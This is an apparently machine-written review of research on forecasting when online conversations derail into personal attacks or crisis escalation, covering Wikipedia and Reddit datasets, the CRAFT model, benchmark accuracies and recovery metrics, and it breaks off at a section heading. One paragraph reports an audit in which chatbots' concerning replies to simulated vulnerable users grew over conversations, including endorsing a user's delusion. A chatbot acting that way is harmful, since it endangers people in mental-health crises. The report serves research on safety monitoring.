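# Forecasting conversational derailment from affective trajectories across dialogue turns

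## What is forecast, from which signals, and how success is measured

Conversational derailment occurs when a civil or stable conversation leads to a harmful outcome, such as a personal attack. Since the late 2010s, researchers in computational linguistics have built systems that follow a conversation message by message and estimate the risk of derailment before it happens. Many of these systems use only the text. Others also track the emotion in each message, on the theory that a conversation that becomes more negative over several turns differs from one that is blunt throughout. Researchers still disagree about whether tracking changes in emotion improves on forecasts from the text alone, and whether any such forecast is accurate enough to act on.

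The definitions below use an invented exchange of six messages between Ana and Ben, who edit the same online article about a bridge. Ana asks why Ben deleted her sentence on the year the bridge opened. Ben replies that her source was a blog. Ana answers that the blog quotes the city archive, as he would know if he had opened it. Ben writes that he is tired of cleaning up after people who cannot follow a simple rule. Ana says she should have linked the archive record itself, and links it. Ben thanks her, restores the sentence and apologises for snapping.

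| Message | Writer | Valence | Estimated probability of a later attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 2 | Ben | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 3 | Ana | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Ben | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| 5 | Ana | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 6 | Ben | 0.80 | 0.10 |

Affect is the emotional state that a message expresses. Researchers can record it as a category, such as anger for Ben's fourth message, or as a position on a scale. The most common scale is valence, which measures how negative or positive the emotion is. Here it runs from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral. The last column shows an imaginary system's forecasts.

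### Three outcomes

The task is to forecast whether Ana and Ben's conversation will turn hostile, with one of them insulting the other. *Trouble on the Horizon* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) uses two collections of such disputes and labels derailment differently in each. For arguments between Wikipedia editors, paid readers judged whether a conversation contained a personal attack. For Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite challenges to their opinions, a conversation counted as derailed if a moderator removed a comment for rudeness, so rude comments that moderators missed count as civil.

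In a crisis-line chat, the outcome is the state of the person seeking help, which can worsen without anyone attacking anyone. People usually arrive in distress, so the useful forecast is whether that distress will ease, persist or deepen into an emergency. In *EMPATH*, Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,478 conversations about grief from Crisis Text Line, a US service where volunteers counsel people by text message, and found that 90.9% opened on a negative emotion.

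Harm can also arise between a user and an AI assistant. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) tested chatbots in conversations with simulated vulnerable users and scored the chatbots' replies. Concerning behaviour increased as conversations went on, more steeply when the simulated user had mania or psychosis than depression. Part of the risk comes from what the assistant writes, so a forecast based only on the user's mood could be wrong, since a user may sound delighted while the chatbot endorses a delusion.

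### Reading emotion from text

The simplest method is a word list. People rate thousands of words in advance, and a program then looks up the words of a message and averages their ratings. Saif Mohammad's survey *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) puts the main English lists at about 20,000 words (the NRC Valence, Arousal, and Dominance Lexicon), 2,500 (AFINN) and 1,000 (ANEW). (Arousal is how agitated or calm an emotion is.) In the NRC list, "nice" has a valence of 0.93 regardless of the words around it. Hipson and Mohammad (2021), in *Emotion Dynamics in Movie Dialogues*, accept that the method ignores context because they average over many words, and they kept only film characters with at least 50 turns of dialogue. A single chat message has too few words for this averaging to help. In Ben's fourth message, "cleaning" and "simple" are harmless words, but the sentence as a whole is hurtful.

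*Assessing effective de-escalation of crisis conversations using transformer-based models and trend statistics* (Tripodi, Buda and colleagues, 2025) reports that VADER, a widely used dictionary-based sentiment scorer, gave the same score of 0.85 to "I feel like everyone really cares about me" and "I feel like nobody really cares about me".

Their own alternative, BERT-EV, adds layers that output a single valence score to BERT, a small language model that converts text into numbers. They trained the combined model on 5,542 social media posts and 1,549 synthetic messages with known scores. BERT-EV gave the two sentences 0.63 and 0.34. They also tried prompting Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose language model, for a number between 0 and 1, which needs no training. It returned 1.0 and 0.0. The order is right, but 0.0 is the bottom of the scale, so a message from someone who feels worse could not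 score lower.

To compare the methods, Tripodi and colleagues had a large panel rate 385 Reddit messages and measured how well each method reproduced the panel's ranking. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, BERT-EV reached 0.64, Llama 0.59 and VADER 0.52. The differences are modest, and the test messages did not come from crisis chats. The Llama model was small because the service cannot send its conversations to an outside company's model.

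A stronger prompted model can beat a BERT-based one. In *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2*, Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues (2026) prompted GPT-5 to rate short texts in which US service workers described how they felt. Its valence scores correlated at 0.67 with the writers' own ratings, against 0.56 for a simple regression on BERT's output. However, BERT itself was not fine-tuned for the task, and fine-tuning matters. In *Beyond Sentiment Classification* (2026), Mistral models fine-tuned to rate emotional intensity outperformed, on every emotion, the same models prompted without examples. Training on text similar to the text being scored probably matters as much as the type of method.

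The service workers' data also show that the emotion outside raters see in a text can differ from what its writer feels, a difference most studies cannot measure. Even the best system in that contest could only partly infer what writers felt, and people in crisis have reasons to hide their distress, for example by writing "I'm fine".

A single labelling error can distort the affective trajectory of a short conversation. Gong and colleagues prompted a small Llama model to choose one of 37 emotions for each message, then converted the emotions to valence with the NRC list. The model labelled one message hopeful although the texter wrote of being lonely and hiding it from the children, with only a son who sometimes understood. The texter was writing in African American Language, for which the researchers consider their labels likely to be unreliable. Such an error adds an upturn in valence where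 the person had none. Using one label per message also hides cases where grief and gratitude occur together.

### What the sequence adds

An affective trajectory is the sequence of affect scores over the turns of a conversation. It may cover all speakers or only one. Ana's scores are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.50, and Ben's are 0.45, 0.15 and 0.80. *Measuring affect dynamics* (Pirla, Taquet and Quoidbach, 2022) describes the usual summaries, which psychologists developed for people who report their mood several times a day. The level is the mean, and variability is the standard deviation. For the six messages together, the level is 0.45 and the variability is 0.20.

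Neither depends on order. Rearrange the six scores so that they fall steadily from 0.80 to 0.15, and the mean and standard deviation stay exactly as they were, although this second conversation ends at its worst point. Other measures tell the two apart:

- The slope of a straight line through the scores is +0.04 per message in the real order and −0.11 in the falling one.
- Instability is the typical jump from one score to the next. Its formula is √(Σ(xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁)² / (n − 1)), where xᵢ is the score of message i and n the number of messages. It comes to 0.23 for the real order and 0.17 for the falling one.
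- Inertia is the correlation between each score and the one before it, and it is high when moods linger.

Turning points need a separate description. Hipson and Mohammad define a "home base" as the band in which a person's scores usually lie, then record how far each excursion outside it goes, how fast it reaches its peak and how fast it returns. Ben's fourth message would be the peak of such an excursion.

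In crisis chats, emotions take widely varying paths between the first and last messages. The grief conversations that Gong and colleagues studied opened negatively and 70.9% ended on a positive emotion, but 84.1% of texters' negative messages were followed by another negative message from the same texter. Grouping the conversations by the shape of their distress curves produced five types of roughly equal size, including early resolution, late recovery and unresolved high distress. Comparing only the first and last messages would not distinguish early recoveries from late ones.

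A forecaster has only part of the curve, though. After message 4, the slope of Ana and Ben's exchange is −0.12, about as steep as in the version that never recovers, and the forecaster could not predict the apology from the four scores.

The contribution of the finer measures is also uncertain. Pirla and colleagues note that researchers still debate whether several of them add anything to the simpler ones, and *Associations Between Daily EMA of Emotional Exhaustion and Monthly Burnout Symptoms*, a study of people returning to work, describes the added predictive value of inertia as mixed and often small. Pirla and colleagues had at least 50 mood reports per person, whereas a six-message conversation provides only five changes from one message to the next.

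The most encouraging result for trajectories comes from Hryhoryeva and colleagues, who also tried to predict how a writer's valence would change by the next entry. Predictions from the last self-rating alone correlated at 0.62 with the real change. Adding BERT features from the text lowered the correlation to 0.43, and the best system (0.68) used recent ratings and a user profile but no text. These results give limited support for forecasting derailment, because the system had the writers' own ratings, which no chat monitor has, and the entries were separate diary-like texts with no second speaker. Part of the correlation also follows almost automatically from the limits of the rating scale, since someone who has just reported the lowest possible mood can only stay there or move up.

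### The forecasting task

Detection recognises a harmful event once it is there. Forecasting estimates, before the event, the probability that it will occur later in the conversation. After message k the system computes

P(event | messages 1 to k)

and raises an alarm if this exceeds a threshold T. Researchers call the moment of the alarm the trigger. With T = 0.6, the imaginary system triggers after message 4, when its estimate reaches 0.70. Affect scores can be one of the inputs to P, but the formula does not require them.

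*Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) presents a common test for such systems. Tran and colleagues set T on a separate batch of conversations, choosing the value that gives the most correct verdicts. Under the usual scoring, one crossing of T is final, so the later fall to 0.10 does not cancel the alarm. They also added a measure that gives credit for such a recovery.

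Classifying a finished text is easier than forecasting because the classifier has the whole text and answers once. A live conversation may end or derail at any message, a difficulty Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil call the unknown horizon. They describe two ways earlier work avoided it. Some researchers gave the system every message up to the event, which requires knowing when the event will happen. Others used a fixed window, often the opening messages. A two-message window would miss everything of interest between Ana and Ben, and a long window may include the attack it should predict.

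Deciding again after each message also creates more chances to be wrong. If each message in a calm conversation had an independent 5% chance of pushing the estimate over T, about 40% of calm conversations would have set off an alarm after ten messages. Waiting for more evidence reduces the risk of a hasty alarm but increases the risk of a late one. *Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026) adds that the training data are of little use in deciding when to wait, because each conversation is labelled only for how it ended, not for how tense it was along the way. Developers therefore train their models on the messages just before the final one, which favours recognising immediate tension over slower developments.

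### Counting hits and false alarms

Take 100 conversations, of which 50 end in a personal attack.

| | Alarm before the end | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends in an attack | 38 | 12 | 50 |
| Stays civil | 17 | 33 | 50 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

Gemma2 9B was the most accurate of the 13 models that Tran and colleagues tested on Change My View. Its results, in round numbers, illustrate four measures of success. Recall is the share of derailing conversations for which the system raises an alarm in time (38 of 50, or 76%). The false positive rate is the share of civil conversations that set off an alarm (17 of 50, or 34%). Precision is the share of alarms that are right (38 of 55, or 69%). Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct (38 plus 33 of 100, or 71%).

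Ana and Ben's conversation would be among the 17 false alarms. Whether the alarm was a mistake is debatable, because message 4 was hostile and many such exchanges end badly. The standard measures depend only on how a conversation ends, so an alarm over a real quarrel that subsided counts the same as an alarm over a friendly chat. A threshold of 0.75 would have prevented this alarm, but the system would have missed some attacks in other conversations and caught others later.

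The horizon is the number of messages from an alarm to the attack it forecasts. If Ben had written an insult in message 6, the alarm after message 4 would have had a horizon of two messages. Researchers average the horizon over correctly forecast attacks only, so a system that catches just the obvious cases can still have a long average horizon. Because moderators need time to step in, Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil also measured the notice in hours. Their system's warnings on Wikipedia came three comments ahead on average, and at least three hours ahead in more than half of the cases.

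The table shows an even split because researchers pair each derailing conversation with a civil one of similar length from the same talk page or under the same original post. This pairing stops a model from scoring well merely by learning that politics is contentious, and it sets the accuracy of blind guessing at 50%. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil point out that derailment is relatively rare in real traffic and that a stricter threshold would suit it better. Recall and the false positive rate are calculated without the base rate, which is the share of all monitored conversations that derail, but precision falls steeply as derailment becomes rarer. The false positive rate may still change in practice, because the civil conversations in these collections come from the same contentious threads as the attacks, and ordinary conversations could well set off fewer false alarms.

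## Wikipedia talk pages: predicting an attack from the first exchange

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced the practice of pairing conversations that derail with ones that stay civil in *Conversations Gone Awry*. They asked whether the first comment and its reply already contain signs that a civil conversation will end in a personal attack. Most earlier research on online abuse had aimed to detect abuse already posted. Tran and colleagues credit the paper's dataset and its Reddit successor with spurring the development of forecasting models. The paper's methods are simple by present standards, but researchers still use its data. The study also includes an early comparison between the emotional tone of an opening and the conversational moves in it, such as thanking or questioning.

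Two exchanges illustrate the task. Both are about the Wikipedia article on the deaths of a group of hikers at Dyatlov Pass in 1959. In the first, an editor opens with "Why there's no mention of it here?" and another replies by asking whether they should include a bad source just because it exists. In the second, an editor asks whether a certain newspaper counts as reliable and doubts that the article should rely on it so heavily, and another editor answers the question. Both exchanges are civil disagreements about sources, but one of the conversations ended with an editor insulting another. Most readers would probably guess that it was the first.

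### From 50 million conversations to 635 pairs

Talk pages are editable, so comments can change or disappear after people have replied to them. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the conversations from the edit history of English Wikipedia, which gave them roughly 50 million conversations on 16 million talk pages. Hua, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2018) released *WikiConv*, a similar conversation history that includes edited, deleted and restored comments. Later versions of the derailment dataset draw on it.

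Only about 1% of Wikipedia comments are antisocial, so finding attacks by reading at random would take too long. The researchers first scored every comment for toxicity with Perspective, an automatic classifier. A conversation became a candidate for the derailing group if a comment after the first exchange scored at least 0.6 and every earlier comment scored below 0.4. In candidates for the civil group, every comment scored below 0.4. The attacker had to be one of the two people who wrote the opening exchange, which excluded vandals who joined later.

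The classifier made mistakes, such as scoring sarcastic or self-deprecating jokes as toxic, so paid crowdworkers checked its choices. Three of them read each candidate and judged whether the last comment was a personal attack on someone else in the conversation. Zhang and colleagues kept a conversation only if all three said yes, which left 435 of 3,218 candidates. Crowdworkers then looked for rude, insulting or disrespectful comments before each attack and anywhere in the civil conversations, which removed another 30 pairs. Adding 232 attacks that the researchers had verified themselves brought the final set to 635 pairs, or 1,270 conversations, averaging 4.6 comments each. Requiring all three to agree makes the labels more trustworthy, but the procedure probably misses subtle attacks, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

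Each pair contains one derailing conversation and one civil conversation from the same talk page, as close together in time as possible. This controls for topic because a word like "election" is about as likely to appear in either conversation, so it cannot help a model tell them apart. The researchers also tested each page's pairs with a model trained only on other pages, so it could not rely on patterns specific to that page. The topic control is imperfect because one page can contain both a bitter dispute and a trivial one.

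### Politeness strategies and opening prompts

Since the openings contain no overt hostility, Zhang and colleagues looked for subtler cues. The first set of cues comes from a long-standing theory of politeness. Some strategies, such as greetings, thanks and "please", build rapport. Others soften a demand or disagreement, chiefly through hedges like "it seems" or "I don't think". The researchers added signs of bluntness, including direct questions and sentences that begin with "you" or "your". A program found these by matching patterns in the grammatical structure of each sentence, producing 19 features per comment and 38 for the exchange.

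The other set describes the purpose of a comment, which they call its prompt type. Politeness theory offers no ready list of purposes for Wikipedia, so they let the data suggest one, on the assumption that comments with the same purpose draw similar replies. The method has four steps:

1. Extract recurring phrasings from the comments, such as "let me know", and leave out words tied to a topic.
2. Build a table R of which phrasings occur in which replies, and compress it by singular value decomposition, R ≈ USVᵀ. Each phrasing becomes a short list of numbers (a vector), and phrasings that turn up in similar replies get similar vectors.
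3. Build a second table P of which phrasings in a comment precede which phrasings in its reply, and place it in the same space with P̂ = PVS⁻¹. Each phrasing now has a position that depends on the replies it attracts.
4. Group nearby phrasings into clusters. A new comment belongs to the cluster closest to the average of its phrasings.

The researchers ran this on a separate collection of talk pages without attack labels and chose six clusters. After reading examples, they named the clusters factual check, moderation, coordination, casual remark, action statement and opinion. "Let me know if you agree" is a coordination prompt, and a warning that someone may be blocked from editing is a moderation prompt. Prompt types add 12 features, six for each of the two comments.

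### Which openings led where

Zhang and colleagues compared how often each marker appeared in the openings of derailing and civil conversations. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the marker were equally common in both.

| Marker | Where | More common in conversations that | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | First comment | derailed | < 0.001 |
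| Sentence starting with "you" | First comment | derailed | < 0.001 |
| Factual check | First comment | derailed | < 0.05 |
| "You" anywhere | Reply | derailed | < 0.001 |
| Greeting | First comment | stayed civil | < 0.001 |
| Hedge | First comment | stayed civil | < 0.01 |
| Thanks | First comment | stayed civil | < 0.05 |
| Coordination | First comment | stayed civil | < 0.05 |
| Opinion | First comment | stayed civil | < 0.05 |
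| Sentence starting with "I" or "we" | Reply | stayed civil | < 0.001 |

With so many markers, some will differ by chance. After a correction for the number of tests, the results for factual checks, opinions, thanks and one measure of hedging are no longer significant.

The study's chart shows effect sizes as log-odds ratios, where 0 means that a marker is equally common in both groups. It includes only markers that reached at least 0.2 in some part of the data, and its axis runs from −1 to 1 in Zhang and colleagues' conference slides. If a marker appeared in 30% of civil openings, a value of 0.2 would put it in about 34% of derailing ones, and a value of 1 in about 54%. These are modest tendencies, and many conversations that open with a direct question end well.

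The warning signs come from both people in the exchange, not only the future attacker. When the attacker wrote the first comment, both people tended to be direct, and the other person's reply contained more second-person pronouns than replies in civil conversations did. Zhang and colleagues read this as pushback that may have escalated the dispute. When the attacker replied second, the opening comment was much more like those in civil conversations, and the warning signs became clearer in the reply.

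None of this proves that a blunt opening causes an attack. An editor who begins with "Why" may already be angry about a deleted paragraph, and softer wording would then only hide the anger.

### How well the features predicted attacks

In the prediction test, a model received the first exchange from both conversations in a pair and had to pick the one that would derail. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. Zhang and colleagues used logistic regression, a simple method based on a weighted sum of the features.

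| Information used | Number of features | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Writers' experience and anonymity | 5 | 51.2% |
| Sentiment word list | 4 | 55.4% |
| All words, ignoring order | 5,000 | 56.7% |
| Prompt types | 12 | 59.2% |
| Politeness strategies | 38 | 60.5% |
| Perspective toxicity scores | 2 | 60.5% |
| Politeness and prompts | 50 | 61.6% |
| Politeness, prompts and toxicity | 52 | 64.9% |
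| People | | 72.0% |

With 635 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about four percentage points. The difference between the scores for politeness strategies and prompt types therefore means little, but the six-point lead that the two combined have over the sentiment list is harder to attribute to chance. The lead was larger for attacks that came late. In the 282 pairs where the attack followed the fourth comment, the combined model reached 67.4%, while the sentiment list and the word counts fell to the level of guessing.

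The human figure is less precise, with a margin of error of about nine points. It comes from 100 pairs, each decided by the majority vote of three volunteers who saw only the first exchange. The researchers had verified these pairs by hand, so they may have been clearer than average. People probably had an advantage over the 2018 models, but its size is uncertain. The model with politeness and prompts was right on 80% of the pairs that people got right, so it captured a good part of the same intuition.

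The sentiment result supports only the claim that counting positive and negative words in an opening is a poor way to forecast an attack. It doesn't show that tone is irrelevant. "So what you're saying is" contains no negative word, yet it can put an opponent on the defensive. Perspective, which was trained on whole comments that people had labelled, did as well with two scores as the politeness strategies did with 38 features. Adding its scores to politeness and prompts raised accuracy by about three points, which suggests that tone and moves carry partly different information.

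The toxicity result is hard to interpret. Perspective had an advantage because its developers trained it on Wikipedia comments and because Zhang and colleagues used it to select the conversations. But that selection also removed every opening that scored 0.4 or more, leaving only mild differences to detect. The categories also overlap, since greetings and thanks are politeness strategies that express warmth.

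The study did not test affective trajectories. Two comments allow at most one change in emotion, and none of the features measured that change. The study does provide a baseline for later work. To show that emotion helps predict attacks, a model that includes it should outperform one that uses who asked, thanked, hedged or accused.

The 2018 accuracies come from an easier task than live forecasting, because the method could compare each conversation that derailed with a similar one that stayed civil. When Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil reran the method a year later on an enlarged dataset, judging each conversation separately, it flagged about 58% of those that derailed and 40% of those that stayed civil. The best of the later models that Tran and colleagues tested, which read the conversation as it unfolds, reaches 69.2% accuracy on the enlarged dataset.

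### The missing quarrels

The enlarged dataset has 4,188 conversations. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil used the original labelling procedure but focused on longer conversations, with at least four comments before the attack, because the first collection was skewed towards short ones. They also kept the rule that everything before the attack must be civil, so that models have to forecast the attack and can't succeed by detecting insults already exchanged.

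This filter is also the dataset's main weakness. In the invented bridge dispute between Ana and Ben, Ben's remark about people who cannot follow a simple rule could well count as disrespectful, which would make the conversation ineligible for the civil group even though it ended with an apology. If Ben had gone on to insult Ana, it would have been ineligible for the derailing group too, because the rudeness began before the attack. The dataset therefore has few quarrels that cool down and few that escalate gradually through open rudeness. Most of its attacks follow comments that readers found acceptable.

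Kim and colleagues call the dataset less naturalistic for this reason and focus on Reddit instead. The Signpost (2023), the newspaper of Wikipedia's editors, describes research on a separate collection, WikiDisputes, in which some real Wikipedia disputes did recover, even after a personal attack.

The dataset's filter removes most brief flashes of temper, so a false positive rate measured on it is weak evidence of whether a system can tell them from lasting conflict. The filter also removes many of the sharpest drops in valence before an attack. If a model that tracks emotion does no better on this dataset than one that uses only the words, the reason may be that the filter removed much of the emotional change the model was meant to track.

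## Change My View: a new forecast after every comment

The Change My View dataset, which Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil built from Reddit, has no such filter. Its label depends on whether moderators removed a comment under the forum's Rule 2, "Don't be rude or hostile to other users". These removals are decisions moderators made while running the forum, which is close to what an early-warning system would need to anticipate.

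The controls resemble those for Wikipedia, including the pairing of derailed and civil conversations. The writer of the removed comment must also have taken part earlier in the conversation. The data exclude the opening post, so a model has to forecast from the argument without the opinion that started it.

Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2021), in *Dynamic Forecasting of Conversation Derailment*, ran an automatic toxicity classifier over every comment and found toxic language before the final comment in 31.9% of the Reddit conversations, against 0.1% on Wikipedia. They treat this early toxicity as noise. It is partly useful for studying emotional change, because the Wikipedia data lack quarrels that heat up in stages or cool down again. But it also makes forecasting harder to separate from detection. If moderators overlooked an insult in the third comment and removed the sixth for one, an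 alarm after the third counts as a successful forecast.

The original collection had 6,842 conversations. Tran and colleagues extended the period to 2022 and dropped every conversation in which users or Reddit's automatic systems had deleted a comment, because the surviving text was no longer what the participants had read. That left 19,578 conversations. *ConvoKit*, the software toolkit that distributes the data, lists the same number, with 116,793 comments. Kim and colleagues give 20,576 for their dataset, which they describe as the same, and do not explain the extra 998. The discrepancy has little practical effect, because the model Gemma2 9B has almost the same accuracy in both papers (70.9% and 71.0%).

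### How CRAFT works

Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil's system, CRAFT, produces a new forecast after every comment. They adapted it from the chatbots of the time, which had to keep track of a conversation in order to write the next reply. It works in four steps:

1. **Encode the comment.** A recurrent neural network processes the comment word by word and updates a list of numbers after each word. The list after the last word, cₙ, represents comment n as a whole.
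2. **Encode the conversation.** Another recurrent network combines cₙ with its summary of everything before it: hₙ = f(hₙ₋₁, cₙ). The summary depends on order, so a blunt comment followed by a polite one can give a different result from the reverse.
3. **Forecast.** A small network of three layers converts hₙ into the probability that the conversation will derail. If this exceeds a threshold, the system raises an alarm.
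4. **Repeat** when the next comment arrives.

A few thousand labelled conversations are not enough to train networks of this kind, so the researchers began with a task that needs no labels. They trained the encoders and a text generator to produce the next comment from hₙ, using more than 600,000 Change My View conversations in which no comment had been removed. They then replaced the text generator with the forecasting layers and trained these layers and the encoders on the labelled conversations. Without the first stage, CRAFT did no better than guessing.

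On the original Reddit data, the full system was 63.4% accurate. Its correct alarms came an average of four comments before the conversation derailed, and more than half came at least two hours before. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil compared the full system with simpler methods and with reduced versions of the system.

| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Politeness and prompt types in the first two comments | about 54% |
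| CRAFT, latest comment only | 57.7% |
| CRAFT, comments in random order | 59.5% |
| All words so far, ignoring order | about 60% |
| CRAFT, whole conversation in order | 63.4% |

CRAFT scores four points higher when the comments are in their real order, which is direct evidence that sequence matters. But order involves more than emotion, since shuffling the comments also separates questions from answers and accusations from replies. The size of the gain is also uncertain. Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard trained CRAFT ten times and got an average of 60.5%, and only the best run came close to the published figure.

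The researchers also shuffled the comments before each alarm but left the comment that triggered it in place. On Reddit, 12% of the alarms disappeared, while the other 88% did not depend on the order of the earlier comments.

### Thirteen models on one benchmark

Later researchers kept the comment-by-comment procedure and changed the model. Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard used BERT, which raised average accuracy from 60.5% to 62.0%.

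In *Conversation Derailment Forecasting with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Altarawneh, Jenkin and colleagues (2023) represented each conversation as a graph. They linked every comment to the one it answers, to its replies and to the same user's other comments, which suits a forum where several people may answer the same comment. Their model reached 62.9% with text alone. Adding anonymous user identities and readers' votes on each comment raised this to 64.7%.

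These gains are small. On a test set of 1,368 conversations, the text-only graph's advantage over BERT is about 12 conversations. The votes contributed more, but scores collected afterwards may include votes that readers cast after the attack, which a live system would not have.

Results from different papers are also hard to compare because researchers set their alarm thresholds in different ways. Tran and colleagues therefore trained and tested 13 models under the same conditions on the larger dataset. These were CRAFT, eight BERT-type models, and four generative language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They asked the generative models whether the conversation would derail now or later, and calculated the forecast from the relative probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The table shows results for eight of the 13 models, averaged over five training runs.

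| Model | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Mean horizon (comments) | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 62.8% | 81.1% | 55.5% | 4.7 | +4.9 |
| BERT-base | 65.3% | 70.1% | 39.5% | 4.4 | +1.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | 68.6% | 73.4% | 36.1% | 4.2 | +1.6 |
| DeBERTaV3-large | 68.9% | 73.7% | 36.0% | 4.2 | +1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 73.2% | 33.2% | 4.0 | +1.7 |
| Phi-4 14B | 70.5% | 78.4% | 37.5% | 4.1 | +2.0 |
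| Mistral 7B | 70.7% | 76.0% | 34.6% | 4.0 | +2.9 |
| Gemma2 9B | 71.0% | 76.1% | 34.2% | 3.9 | +1.8 |

Gemma2's 8.2-point lead over CRAFT comes entirely from fewer false alarms. CRAFT catches more of the conversations that derail, but raises an alarm in more than half of those that stay civil.

CRAFT's longer horizon probably has the same cause. Conversations in the dataset average about six comments, so a mean horizon of 4.7 implies that many of CRAFT's alarms came within the first two comments. A long horizon is only useful alongside a low false positive rate, because a system that raised an alarm after the first comment of every conversation would have the longest possible horizon but an accuracy of 50%.

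The choice of threshold matters almost as much as the choice of model. Without threshold tuning, Gemma2 falls to 67.4%, below DeBERTaV3 with a tuned threshold. Nearly tripling the data evidently brought no large improvement. Gemma2 scored slightly higher on the original 6,842 conversations, at 71.9%, but the two test sets differ, so this small difference means little.

Later studies have not clearly raised the score. In May 2026, Kim and colleagues still treated Gemma2 as the best model for the task. Their method, which delays some alarms, reduced false positives but left accuracy at 70.9%. *Forecasting Conversation Derailments Through Generation* (2025) describes a system that generates several possible continuations of the conversation and takes a majority vote on how they end. Kim and colleagues point out that it makes a single prediction just before the final comment, so it avoids the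 problem of the unknown horizon.

Yuan, De Kock and Leckie (2026), in *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting*, use the same 19,578 conversations but report different measures, averaged over several training set sizes. With all the training data, plain RoBERTa-large slightly outperformed their model. RoBERTa-large is already in the benchmark at 68.6%.

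All the models in the benchmark are small by 2026 standards. Yuan and colleagues note that earlier tests of prompted large language models mostly used whole conversations or summaries. The 71% is therefore the best result for small models trained on this task, and a current frontier model might do better.

### Measuring recovery

Letting the first alarm settle the verdict is the wrong test for a tool that shows people a running estimate, because they need the estimate to fall when they manage to calm things down. Tran and colleagues therefore added a measure of recovery. A forecast recovers if the system raises an alarm at some point but its final forecast, made before the last comment, is back below the threshold. The recovery is correct if the conversation stays civil and incorrect if it derails after all. With CR correct recoveries and IR incorrect ones among N conversations,

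Recovery = CR/N − IR/N

Ana and Ben's exchange would count as a correct recovery. The imaginary system's forecast was 0.70 after message 4, which raised an alarm because it was above the threshold of 0.6, and it fell to 0.35 after message 5.

Suppose their conversation is one of ten, and five of the ten stay civil while five derail. The system raises an alarm in three of the civil ones and four of the derailing ones. It later withdraws two of the false alarms and one of the correct ones. Recovery is 2/10 − 1/10 = 0.1, which would appear in the benchmark as +10.

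Tran and colleagues show that this number equals the difference between two accuracies. If any alarm is final, the system in the example classifies six conversations correctly, four that derailed and two that stayed civil. If only its last forecast counts, it classifies seven correctly, three that derailed and four that stayed civil. By the same arithmetic, Gemma2's last forecasts are 72.8% accurate and CRAFT's are 67.7% accurate, which narrows the gap between them from 8.2 points to 5.1. Much of CRAFT's deficit therefore comes from early alarms that its later forecasts reverse.

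A poor system can get a high recovery score because it raises more false alarms that it can later withdraw. CRAFT has the highest recovery score in the benchmark but the lowest accuracy. Gemma2 withdrew a larger share of its false alarms, about 49% compared with about 43% for CRAFT, and both systems withdrew about 17% of their correct alarms.

Yuan and colleagues object to the any-alarm rule for a related reason, that one stray forecast can misclassify a civil conversation. They average the forecasts over the whole conversation and compare the average with a threshold. For Ana and Ben, the average over the first five messages is 0.39, so a brief flare-up would not trigger an alarm at a threshold of 0.6. However, the full average is available only after the conversation ends, and low early forecasts would dilute a correct late warning.

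### Forecasting from the latest comment alone

To check whether recovery measures something that accuracy doesn't, Tran and colleagues tested two of their best models without conversational context, giving them only the latest comment at each step. Everything else stayed the same, including the rule that any alarm is final. The last column below adds accuracy and recovery to give the accuracy of the last forecast.

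| Model | Input | Accuracy | Recovery | Accuracy of last forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTaV3-large | Conversation so far | 68.9% | +1.1 | 70.0% |
| DeBERTaV3-large | Latest comment | 67.9% | −3.5 | 64.4% |
| Gemma2 9B | Conversation so far | 71.0% | +1.8 | 72.8% |
| Gemma2 9B | Latest comment | 68.7% | −4.7 | 64.0% |

Without context, DeBERTaV3 lost 1.0 point of accuracy and 4.6 points of recovery. Gemma2 lost 2.3 and 6.5.

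The small loss of accuracy is surprising if derailment builds up over several comments. The scoring explains part of it. When any alarm is final, a model without context may raise an alarm at a hostile comment and drop it one comment later, but the alarm still counts. The verdict then depends on the single most alarming comment, which a model can judge fairly well in isolation. When only the last forecast counts, DeBERTaV3 loses 5.6 points without context and Gemma2 loses 8.8.

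One of the paper's example conversations shows how this can happen. A user compares the differences between human races to those between a poodle and a wolf, and another user calls this "Absolute nonsense". The first user then contrasts his own height, weight and German ancestry with those of the average Filipino man. The next comment is a personal attack. On its own, the comment about height and weight is mostly a list of measurements, so a model without context could easily stop predicting derailment just before the attack. A valence score might well rise there too, because the comment is calmer than the one before it.

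This limits what an affective trajectory could add, because researchers would calculate it from the same comments that the models already process. If the full text of the earlier comments adds only one or two points to the decision to raise an alarm at all, emotion scores taken from that text would probably add little there. They could help more in deciding whether an alarm should stand, where the earlier comments add 5.6 to 8.8 points.

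It is unknown how much of that value comes from emotion, because the experiment removed the emotional content of the earlier comments together with the topic, the disputed claim and the history between the speakers. A direct test would keep the words and add or scramble only the emotion scores. Altarawneh and colleagues suggest adding such scores to their graph model in future work, and later studies have tried emotion labels as inputs.

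The loss in the benchmark may be small because newer language models extract more from a single comment than CRAFT could. A less likely reason is that the dataset understates the value of context. In nearly a third of its conversations someone is openly hostile before the end, and a model can recognize an insult without seeing the earlier comments. CRAFT's results do not fit this explanation well, because removing its conversation encoder lowered its score by 5.7 points on Reddit but only 1.6 on Wikipedia, where the earlier comments are civil.

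### Why training favours present tension

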